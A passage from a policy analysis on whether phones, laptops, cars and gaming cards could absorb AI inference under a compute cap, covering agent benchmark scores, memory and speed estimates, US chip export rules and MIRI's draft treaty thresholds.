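Data centers already run deferrable jobs of this kind, often at night or at a discount, to fill hours when accelerators would otherwise be idle. Moving these jobs to cars would free accelerators, but it would help a country short of them during the day only if the jobs had been competing with daytime users.

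### Tesla's robotaxis and Supercharger boxes

Tesla could use its own cars instead of asking private owners for theirs. It started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026. Musk says almost all Cybercabs will stay in Tesla's own fleet (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one*). Tesla could choose where they park, supply the power and network, and keep strangers away from the computers. But a robotaxi earns money by driving, so a successful fleet would have fewer idle hours than private cars. US regulators are also questioning whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards.

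Tesla's more recent plans don't use cars. In July 2026 Musk described the Megapod, a box that combines ordinary server processors with AI4 computers, according to *Tesla's 'Megapod' Turns Superchargers Into AI Compute Nodes*, a blog post by BASENOR, a company that sells Tesla accessories. Tesla could install the boxes at its Supercharger stations, which have about 7 gigawatts of grid capacity, much of it idle when few cars are charging. Unlike a car, a Megapod would stay in place and have a permanent connection.

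For the purposes of a cap, such a box is a small data center filled with car chips. Tesla already trains models on AI4 chips alongside Nvidia chips in its own data center, and Musk said on the 2025 call that surplus AI5 chips could go there too. A cap that exempted chips designed for cars would therefore let Tesla install as many of them as it liked in data centers.

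## Coding agents: work that small models do not yet take over

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work in many steps. The model gets a task, such as fixing a bug, and writes a command to open a file or run a test. The program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model uses to choose the next step. A hard task can take hundreds of steps. The main Stanford results, which cover single questions, don't show whether local models could take over this work.

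Long tasks magnify small differences between models. If a model gets 99 percent of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it will finish only 13 percent. Real agents do better because they see error messages and can try again, but a slightly weaker model can still fail far more tasks.

### What the scores measure

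Terminal-Bench is a widely used test for agents. Agents attempt tasks through a computer's command line, and their success is checked automatically. Its several versions have different tasks, so a score on version 2.0 can't be compared directly with one on version 4.0.

The score also depends on the agent program that connects the model to the computer. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* reports that GPT-5 scored between 33.9 and 49.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with four different programs. On version 2.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6 percent on the official leaderboard with the program Terminus 2, but 84.6 percent in a comparison by Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. A gap of five or ten points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

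### Scores by device

Nobody appears to have published a Terminal-Bench score for a model that fits comfortably on a phone. The closest model with a score is Qwen3.5-9B, which got 9.2 percent on version 2.0, according to AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0*. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 4.5 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro. It is about the right size for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

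A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can do much better. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights and takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table compares Qwen's reported scores for this model and three leading cloud models from mid-2026. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE test agents on software engineering.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
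|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |

The laptop model trails the cloud models by 12 to 16 points on Terminal-Bench and by 17 to 31 on DeepSWE, where every model scores lower. These are the developer's own results, and the cloud scores come from a separate table, so the settings may differ. Qwen ran its small model with Terminus on Terminal-Bench and with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, on the other two benchmarks, where it used a 256,000-token context window. The released weights take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, and Qwen gives no scores for a 4-bit version. If quantization lowers scores as much here as it did on the Stanford exam questions, a laptop would score about five points lower, and perhaps even lower on long tasks, where errors add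 up.

A workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits and avoid that loss. It can also hold larger models, but these aren't necessarily better agents. GPT-OSS-120B was the best single local model in the Stanford study, yet *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2*, a blog comparison from April 2026, lists its score on version 2.0 as 18.7 percent and its 4-bit file as 62.8 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the laptop model above, has a file of less than 17 gigabytes. The newsletter AI Realist reports that it scored 59.3 percent on the same version, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 59.1. How a developer trains a model for agent work matters more here than the model's size in memory.

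DeepSeek V4 Flash may be the strongest candidate for a workstation. AI Realist reports that it has 304 billion weights and that its July release has a claimed score of 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8. At 4 bits per weight it would need 152 gigabytes, more than the 128 gigabytes in a high-memory MacBook Pro. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes a version for that laptop that stores many of the weights in about 2 bits, so it may not match the 82.7 percent score.

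### Newer and harder tests

The cloud models in the table are no longer the newest. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Artificial Analysis' independent runs on a newer version of the benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest, at 67.2 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1, so even the best models fail about a third of the tasks.

Artificial Analysis also combines several benchmarks into one index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B on an earlier version of the index, while its *Qwen3.8 27B* lists 20 on the current version. The score fell because the tests became harder. Artificial Analysis says the current index has nine parts, including Terminal-Bench 4.1 and other demanding tests. Cloud models presumably lost points too, so the drop doesn't measure how far the small model trails them. At 20, Qwen3.8-27B is still among the leading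 open models of its size.

### The same model on a Mac and on eight H100s

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of agents alongside their main study. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants that can use tools, and 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent programs were OpenHands for GAIA and Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench. They ran the same models on a Mac with an M4 Max and 128 gigabytes of memory, and on a server with eight H100s.

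| Test and model | Solved on the Mac | Solved on eight H100s | Time on the Mac, relative to the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% | 11.2 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 30.4% | 10.5 times |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% | 11.0 times |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% | 11.0 times |

This test compares hardware, because both machines ran the same model, apart from quantization on the Mac. Similar scores are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show that a Mac can replace a frontier model. With the same agent program, Opus 4.8 solved about twice as many tasks on the official version 2.1 leaderboard as MiniMax-M2.5 did here, although the two task sets aren't identical.

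The figures also need caution. The Mac's score is exactly 2.2 points lower in all four rows, which would be a strange coincidence, since each score has a margin of error of about two to four points. According to the paper's caption, the Mac takes 12 to 15 times as long as the H100s, but the measurements next to it give a ratio of about 11. For MiniMax-M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, the Mac takes 22.3 seconds per query and the server 2.0. An agent could hardly finish a whole terminal task in two seconds, so the times may refer to single steps, or to total time divided among tasks that ran in parallel. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

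The factor of 11 also doesn't mean that 11 Macs could replace the server. Its eight H100s have 49 times the memory bandwidth of an M4 Max, and they were mostly idle in the Terminal-Bench test. Together they drew 1,151 watts, or 144 each, while an H100 can draw up to 700. With batching, they could have run many more agents at once.

### Memory for long conversations

An agent's conversation grows with every file it opens and every command it runs, and so does the key-value cache. The size of the cache per token follows from the model's design:

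bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text, compares the current token with the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads, and each key-value head stores a key and a value of a fixed length, the head size.

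Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads with a head size of 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number:

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes

A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, nearly four times the size of the model's 4-bit weights. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can't hold both.

Newer models need less memory per token. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 use ordinary attention, with 4 key-value heads and a head size of 256. The other 48 condense the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Memory use therefore grows by 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes, or about 66 kilobytes, per token.

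| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 14.7 GB | 18.7 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | 6.6 GB | 20.1 GB |

The newer model has more than three times as many weights but needs only slightly more memory in total. It fits on a 32-gigabyte laptop with some room for other programs. But at the model's full context length of 262,144 tokens, the cache would grow to 17 gigabytes and the total to almost 31. That would leave too little memory for the operating system or the software the agent is working on. An owner could store the cache at 8 bits, which halves it, or have the agent summarize old steps and delete them. Either can make the agent less accurate. The coding scores above come from runs that allowed about the full context length, so a laptop might not reproduce them on the longest tasks even with a perfect copy of the weights.

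### Hours instead of minutes

A long conversation also takes time to process. Qwen3.8-27B took in 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million when it ran the index, according to Artificial Analysis. That ratio of 77 to 1 is high because an agent program normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. A machine that has kept the cache needs to process only the new tokens, but a laptop that runs out of memory and discards the cache has to process the whole conversation again. For 100,000 tokens, that takes at least 5.4 quadrillion operations with this model. An H100 could do them in about five seconds at its full rated speed, while an M4 Max would need more than five minutes at the speed estimated in the section on laptops.

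Writing is also slow because all 27 billion weights are active for every token. At 4 bits per weight, a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 130 gigabytes per second can write at most about 10 tokens per second, and an M4 Max about 40. Artificial Analysis measured 64 tokens per second from a cloud service and an average of 28.8 minutes per task. If the model was writing for most of that time, each task took about 110,000 tokens, mostly reasoning. The M4 Max would need at least 45 minutes to write that many tokens, and the ordinary laptop more than three hours. The model can predict several tokens at once, much as in speculative decoding, which could shorten these times, but heat, other programs and a growing cache would lengthen them.

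A three-hour wait is acceptable for some work. A programmer could leave a laptop updating old code overnight, then run the project's tests in the morning. If the tests fail, a data-center model can take over. This kind of cascade suits programming better than chat because tests often catch plausible-looking wrong answers. But a programmer who needs each result before giving the next instruction would spend most of the working day waiting.

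### How quickly devices catch up

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that anyone with a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its most recent estimate for consumer hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates it to August 2025, so it predates every model in this section's first table.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to agents on laptops. It relies on two sets of exam questions, a ranking by users and an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, none of which mainly tests agents. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, like a good laptop, but reads it more than ten times as fast. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

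Terminal-Bench 2.1 allows a rough check of Epoch AI's range. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 74.4 percent on the official leaderboard with Terminus 2. Qwen3.8-27B, released nine months later, has a self-reported score of 73.0 percent. Two newer cloud models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, score below 73.0 percent with Terminus 2, so the lag on this benchmark could be shorter than nine months. This agrees with that range, provided that independent tests confirm Qwen's score and that the model keeps it after quantization.

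Size explains part of the lag. The best open models of any size, most of them far too big for a laptop, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the lag in cybersecurity is 6 to 7 months.

These lags support an optimistic view of devices under a cap. In about a year, a good laptop may be able to do any job that a data-center agent can do today, such as moving a program to a new version of a library. The hardware doesn't have to improve. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the maximum memory stayed the same. The score of 47 is listed for the compressed DeepSeek model but may have been measured on the full version, in which case the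 real improvement was smaller. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2 percent on DeepSWE, up from 13.3 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size.

The pessimistic view is that users will ask for harder jobs as agents improve. Once agents can fix a bug reliably, programmers ask them to build whole features, which again requires the largest models. Benchmarks have followed this pattern. The Terminal-Bench team keeps removing old tasks and adding new ones, and is looking for harder ones. The newsletter Interconnects says the focus of benchmarking shifts about every 12 to 18 months, and argues that scores have become a less reliable guide to a model's usefulness in practice.

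Both views can be right, because old jobs don't disappear when new ones arrive. The effect on a capped country depends on how much of the total work is still the older, easier kind. Current behavior favors the pessimistic view, since programmers who could run models that match last year's frontier on their own machines still pay for the newest cloud models. But cloud models are plentiful now. Under a cap, higher prices or waiting times might lead programmers to accept year-old quality for much of their work.

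A cap could also slow the progress of small models. Developers often train them on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. If a cap delayed better large models, developers would have less to distill. Models on devices might match the best large models sooner, but only because the large models were improving more slowly.

### How much of the demand comes from agents

Available data show that agents' use of computing is growing fast, but not what share of all inference it makes up. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month. These researchers work at the frontier and don't pay those prices themselves, so use at ordinary companies is probably growing more slowly. Across the market, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded in June that demand for tokens appeared to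 be growing much faster than supply.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A cap set in TPP wouldn't prevent such gains, just as it wouldn't prevent those from the H200's faster memory.

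Agents can take most of the computing even if they account for few of the requests. If one request in a hundred goes to an agent that writes 110,000 tokens, and the other 99 are chat questions with 500-token answers, the agent writes 69 percent of all the tokens. If the agent writes only 10,000 tokens, its share is still 17 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a local model that can answer 71 percent of single questions might relieve data centers of a much smaller share of their work.

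## US export rules: how an existing limit treats consumer chips

US export law already distinguishes data-center chips from the chips in phones, PCs and cars. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods whose export BIS restricts, combines two measures of performance with a test of how the maker designed and marketed the chip.

### The thresholds in entry 3A090

The thresholds come from the text in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They still seem to be in force. A BIS amendment in April 2026 changed only dates in one of the entry's notes, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not list the thresholds among the main changes of November 2026.

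The export rules use two measures of a chip's performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is added up over all the processing units on the chip. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters, excluding silicon made with older types of transistor. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and a main piece of silicon of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.5.

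The entry uses performance density as well as TPP because a company could otherwise avoid the limit by selling smaller chips, and its customers could buy more of them. Four chips with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimeters each would provide a total TPP of 8,000. Each has a density of 10, so the entry covers them if their maker sells them for data centers. The entry doesn't cover a less advanced chip that needs 800 square millimeters to reach a TPP of 2,000, because its density is 2.5.

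| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Paragraph a | Paragraph a, with license exceptions |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 5.92 or more | Paragraph a | Not covered |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 3.2 to 5.91 | Paragraph b | Not covered |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 3.19 | Paragraph b | Not covered |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Not covered | Not covered |

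Paragraph b covers weaker data-center chips, which exporters can often ship under a license exception. Under the marketing test in the last column, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The entry's notes don't define "designed or marketed."

A consumer chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more is on the list, but two license exceptions can let its exporter ship it without a full license application. For shipments to China, the exporter has to notify BIS in advance, as Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* (2024) describes, and BIS can then refuse. For most other restricted destinations, the exporter doesn't have to give notice.

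The entry explicitly includes neural processors (NPUs) and graphics processors. An NPU therefore falls outside the entry only if it is slow enough or if its maker sells it for other uses.

### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese versions

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, applied to chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released that month, has no such links, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China.

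A year later, BIS dropped link speed and adopted performance density instead, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. From then on, a chip's own speed was enough to put it on the list. Nvidia advertises 1,321 TOPS for the RTX 4090 at 8 bits. That is a sparse figure, so the calculation uses half of it:

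660.5 × 8 = 5,284 TPP

This is a third of an H100, but it exceeds 4,800 by 10 percent, so selling the card only to gamers couldn't take it off the list. Nvidia could have notified BIS and tried to use the exception for consumer chips. Instead, it introduced a slower card for China in December 2023, the RTX 4090 D, with 14,592 processing cores in place of 16,384. Nvidia advertises 1,177 TOPS for this one:

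588.5 × 8 = 4,708 TPP

The new card is 2 percent below the limit. It uses the same silicon design, about 608 square millimeters in area, so its performance density is still 7.7. If Nvidia marketed it for data centers, it would fall under paragraph a.

Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The table applies the formula for the maximum writing speed to Nvidia's published specifications, with Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits.

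| Card | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 252 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 252 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 448 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 448 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 336 tokens/s |

The first cut in each generation did not change how fast the card generates an answer for one user, because Nvidia left the memory unchanged. Chinese buyers only wait a little longer while the card processes the prompt. The V2, from August 2025, has less memory and a quarter less bandwidth. Nvidia apparently made that change because the US government had begun to restrict sales to China of chips with high memory bandwidth.

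### A phone chip and a car computer

The iPhone 16 Pro's NPU has a TPP of at most 560, far below the lowest threshold of 1,600. It would be exempt even if Apple sold it for servers, so the marketing test doesn't matter here. A phone's NPU would need 200 non-sparse TOPS at 8 bits to reach that threshold.

The best Macs are closer to the limit. Apple's M5 Ultra has an estimated TPP of 2,000, so whether the rule covers it depends on the marketing test, unless its silicon is large enough to keep its performance density low.

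With an estimated TPP of 4,000, Nvidia's DRIVE Thor is exempt because it is a chip for cars. Chip factories can't normally print a single piece of silicon larger than about 858 square millimeters, so if Thor is one piece, its density is at least 4.7. A data-center chip with those figures would fall under paragraph b, or under paragraph a if it were smaller than 676 square millimeters. If Nvidia's advertised 1,000 TOPS were a non-sparse figure, Thor's TPP would be 8,000 and the entry would cover it despite its use in cars. But the Chinese carmaker Li Auto sells cars with a version of Thor, which fits the lower estimate better.

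The entry applies to each chip, not to the car's total. NIO's four Orin chips have a TPP of at most 2,032 each, so all four are exempt even if they add up to half an H100. Each of XPeng's three Turing chips would be on the list if the company's figure is non-sparse, which gives a TPP of 5,867, and exempt if it is sparse, which gives 2,933.

XPeng designs its own chips, and a Chinese designer might describe an AI accelerator as a car chip when ordering from a foreign factory. BIS therefore requires factories and chip-packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is a data-center chip under paragraph a. A customer's assurance isn't enough to overcome this presumption, but a data sheet from a chip designer that BIS has approved or authorized is. A chip also overcomes the presumption if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors and is packaged either by the factory outside China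 and other restricted countries or by an approved packaging company. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip from 2023, has 19 billion transistors, and the chip in the RTX 4090 has 76 billion. Transistor count therefore separates phone chips from large processors regardless of their intended use, but it can't separate a large gaming chip from an accelerator. The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions for designers from China and some other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

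### The AI Diffusion Rule: caps by country

Entry 3A090 specifies which chips need a license but sets no limit on how many a country can get. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added such limits. BIS wanted to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of advanced chips. According to Kharon, the rule would have divided the world into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could have expected refusals, and most of the world would have been in between.

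Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 49,874 H100-equivalents

Every country in this tier had the same standard allocation, so India could import as much as Luxembourg. Governments could negotiate for more, and companies that met strict security conditions could build larger data centers outside the allocation.

The rule also had a low-volume exemption that let a company import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allocation. This spared universities and small firms the wait for a license, but thirty companies that each used the full exemption could import more in one year than the country's entire three-year allocation.

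Unlike a true cap, these limits left out chips already in a country and chips made without American technology.

Consumer hardware was mostly outside the allocations. Chips below 4,800 TPP that weren't for data centers stayed off the list. Faster gaming cards now required a license for export to any country, but the exceptions for consumer chips remained, with revisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A card exported under an exception needs no license, so it presumably wouldn't have counted toward an allocation.

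This exemption made the caps workable. If the rule had counted phones, 2.8 million iPhone 16 Pros would have used up a country's allocation, and many middle-tier countries have more than 2.8 million recent iPhones.

Nvidia publicly opposed the rule as soon as it appeared, objecting in part that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. This was true of the fastest cards, since the RTX 4090 had previously needed a license for only about 40 countries. But most gaming cards weren't on the list at all, and someone who bought a gaming PC in Brazil or Poland would hardly have noticed the rule. The objection is stronger as a warning about the future, because the threshold is fixed at 4,800 and each faster generation brings cheaper gaming cards closer to it.

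Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. It "has never been enforced," according to the rescission notice quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no evidence of how country caps would have worked, or of whether buyers would have moved to consumer cards to avoid them.

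### H200 sales tied to US sales

In January 2026, the US adopted another numerical limit, which applies only to exports to China and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider export applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials previously expected to refuse these applications.

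Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, meets both conditions. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's B200 meets neither condition, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. Unlike the thresholds in entry 3A090, these conditions include bandwidth.

The volume limit caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the US. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A product's limit stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips. Each product has its own limit, so the rule doesn't fix a total for China. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, so the limit hasn't mattered much so far.

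The exporter also has to certify that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the US has to test a sample from each batch before export, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the maker's data sheet for the chip's performance. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on similar chips at the same time. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to enter the US for testing, and the duty appears designed to apply when they do.

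Later changes dealt with Chinese companies outside China. In May, BIS confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries also need licenses, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule on remote access added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where shipments of listed chips need a license, with an exception for American companies. This brought the total to about 45, according to Legal 500.

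### Chips whose use changes after sale

The marketing test places almost no burden on ordinary buyers. Nobody has to register a gaming PC or report where it is. BIS deals mainly with a small number of chip designers, factories and exporters, who know how they market their products. A purely technical threshold high enough to exempt gaming cards would also exempt many data-center chips.

The test can restrict a slower chip more than a faster one. Nvidia's L4 data-center card and RTX 4070 Ti gaming card use the same silicon design, which measures about 295 square millimeters. By Nvidia's specifications, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so it falls under paragraph a. The RTX 4070 Ti is exempt, even though it has a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7.

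In a server, the gaming card offers more computing power than the L4 but has half the memory. Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software has restricted data-center use since 2017, but the chip works the same in a data center. After the 2023 rule, hardware news sites reported that workshops in China were taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them with slimmer coolers so that several would fit in one server.

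The November 2026 rule on remote access partly addresses such changes of use because it can apply to listed chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data center abroad later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another restricted country, its operator needs authorization at that point. The rule considerably extends export law. BIS had previously advised that providing computing as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

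About 2,270 RTX 4090s would reach the 12-million threshold. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centers, which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites connected to work as a single pool. It isn't clear whether thousands of gaming PCs in private homes, rented out through a network like Salad's, would count as linked data centers.

The new control covers only chips on the list, and a chip below 4,800 TPP isn't on it if its maker didn't design or market it for data centers, wherever the buyer installs it. A data center abroad could fill its racks with RTX 4090 Ds and rent them to Chinese companies without reaching the control's threshold, though a separate control, such as the one on supercomputers, might still apply. Tesla's AI4 would stay off the list even if Tesla sold it for data centers, in any number, because its reported 100 to 150 TOPS gives it a TPP of at most 1,200.

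## The MIRI draft treaty: which devices would be counted

Entry 3A090 of the US export rules applies to each chip separately, however many a data center holds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that adds up the capacity of all the chips in a group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text and a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, but the draft's definitions are specific enough to apply to phones, computers and cars.

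### Limits on training, not on inference

The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors, but smaller runs would not. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. An iPhone 16 Pro running its NPU at full advertised speed would need about nine years to perform 10²² operations.

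Inference would remain legal. Scher and colleagues describe running existing services such as ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips, and operators could continue it under monitoring. People could also keep using open models, because the authors think stopping them isn't feasible. For example, anyone with a copy of GPT-OSS-120B could go on running it, although nobody could train another model on that scale (about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the authors' figures).

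The draft could lead to something close to an accelerator cap, though it is not one itself. An Executive Council, initially the US and China, could limit how many AI chips factories produce each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. A technical body could order operators to switch off chips whose use it couldn't verify. It could also restrict chips' memory bandwidth, which would directly reduce how fast they generate answers. Any of these measures would make inference in data centers scarcer and could move some demand to devices.

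The draft also restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips. If NPUs count as AI chips, the restriction would presumably apply to the designers of phone processors, and devices might stop improving.

### Which chips count, and when

The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and lists GPUs, TPUs and NPUs as examples. The same wording appears in MIRI's annotated web text and in the latest version of the report. Taken literally, this definition would cover part of every recent phone and laptop.

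Most duties, however, apply only to a covered chip cluster, which is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,440. (The latest report gives 253,184 because it no longer rounds up the H100's speed. The difference is too small to matter here.) Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
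- they are "networked to perform workloads together."

Governments would have to move every covered cluster into a facility declared to the technical body and open to inspectors. Within 120 days, they would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and continue to use them remotely.

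Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to notice when somebody assembles a new cluster. The commentary limits this duty to sales above 1 H100-equivalent. It also rejects a full register of these chips, partly because the authors expect few to remain once governments have recorded the clusters.

Under the timetable, authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. The timetable lists "Never" as the planned registration date for a single H100-equivalent.

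### Why the line is at 16

The authors chose 16 partly because of how long prohibited training would take. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half their maximum speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered group could therefore pass the monitoring threshold, but would take impractically long to reach the threshold for the ban. The paper considers the remaining risk small, provided that governments also restrict research into better training methods.

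Cost was another reason. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. It also estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That is about right for the best gaming PCs, but it greatly overstates the capacity of ordinary laptops.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They call the limit of 16 a best guess that the technical body might have to lower, for example to 8.

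### Five cases

The table applies the compute limit to devices from the earlier sections.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Covered cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| One iPhone 16 Pro | 0.02 | No |
| 1,000 iPhones, each used separately by its owner | 17.7 | Probably not |
| One Mac with an M5 Ultra and 512 GB of memory | 0.13 | No |
| One car with Nvidia's DRIVE Thor | 0.25 | No |
| 1,000 such cars whose operator sells their capacity | 253 | Probably yes |

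The 1,000 phones together exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so they fall outside the definition only if "any set of AI chips" means chips that somebody has brought together. Read literally, the phrase could cover any thousand phones in a country. That reading is very unlikely to be the intended one, because the draft lets owners keep small groups of chips as long as they don't combine them into a cluster.

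The condition that the chips be in the same place is a bigger problem. A warehouse with 1,000 new iPhones in boxes would meet it, as would an office tower with 800 Copilot+ PCs or a dealer's lot with 64 Thor cars, because the definition doesn't require the chips to be connected or even switched on. A real agreement would need an exception for stock and ordinary offices.

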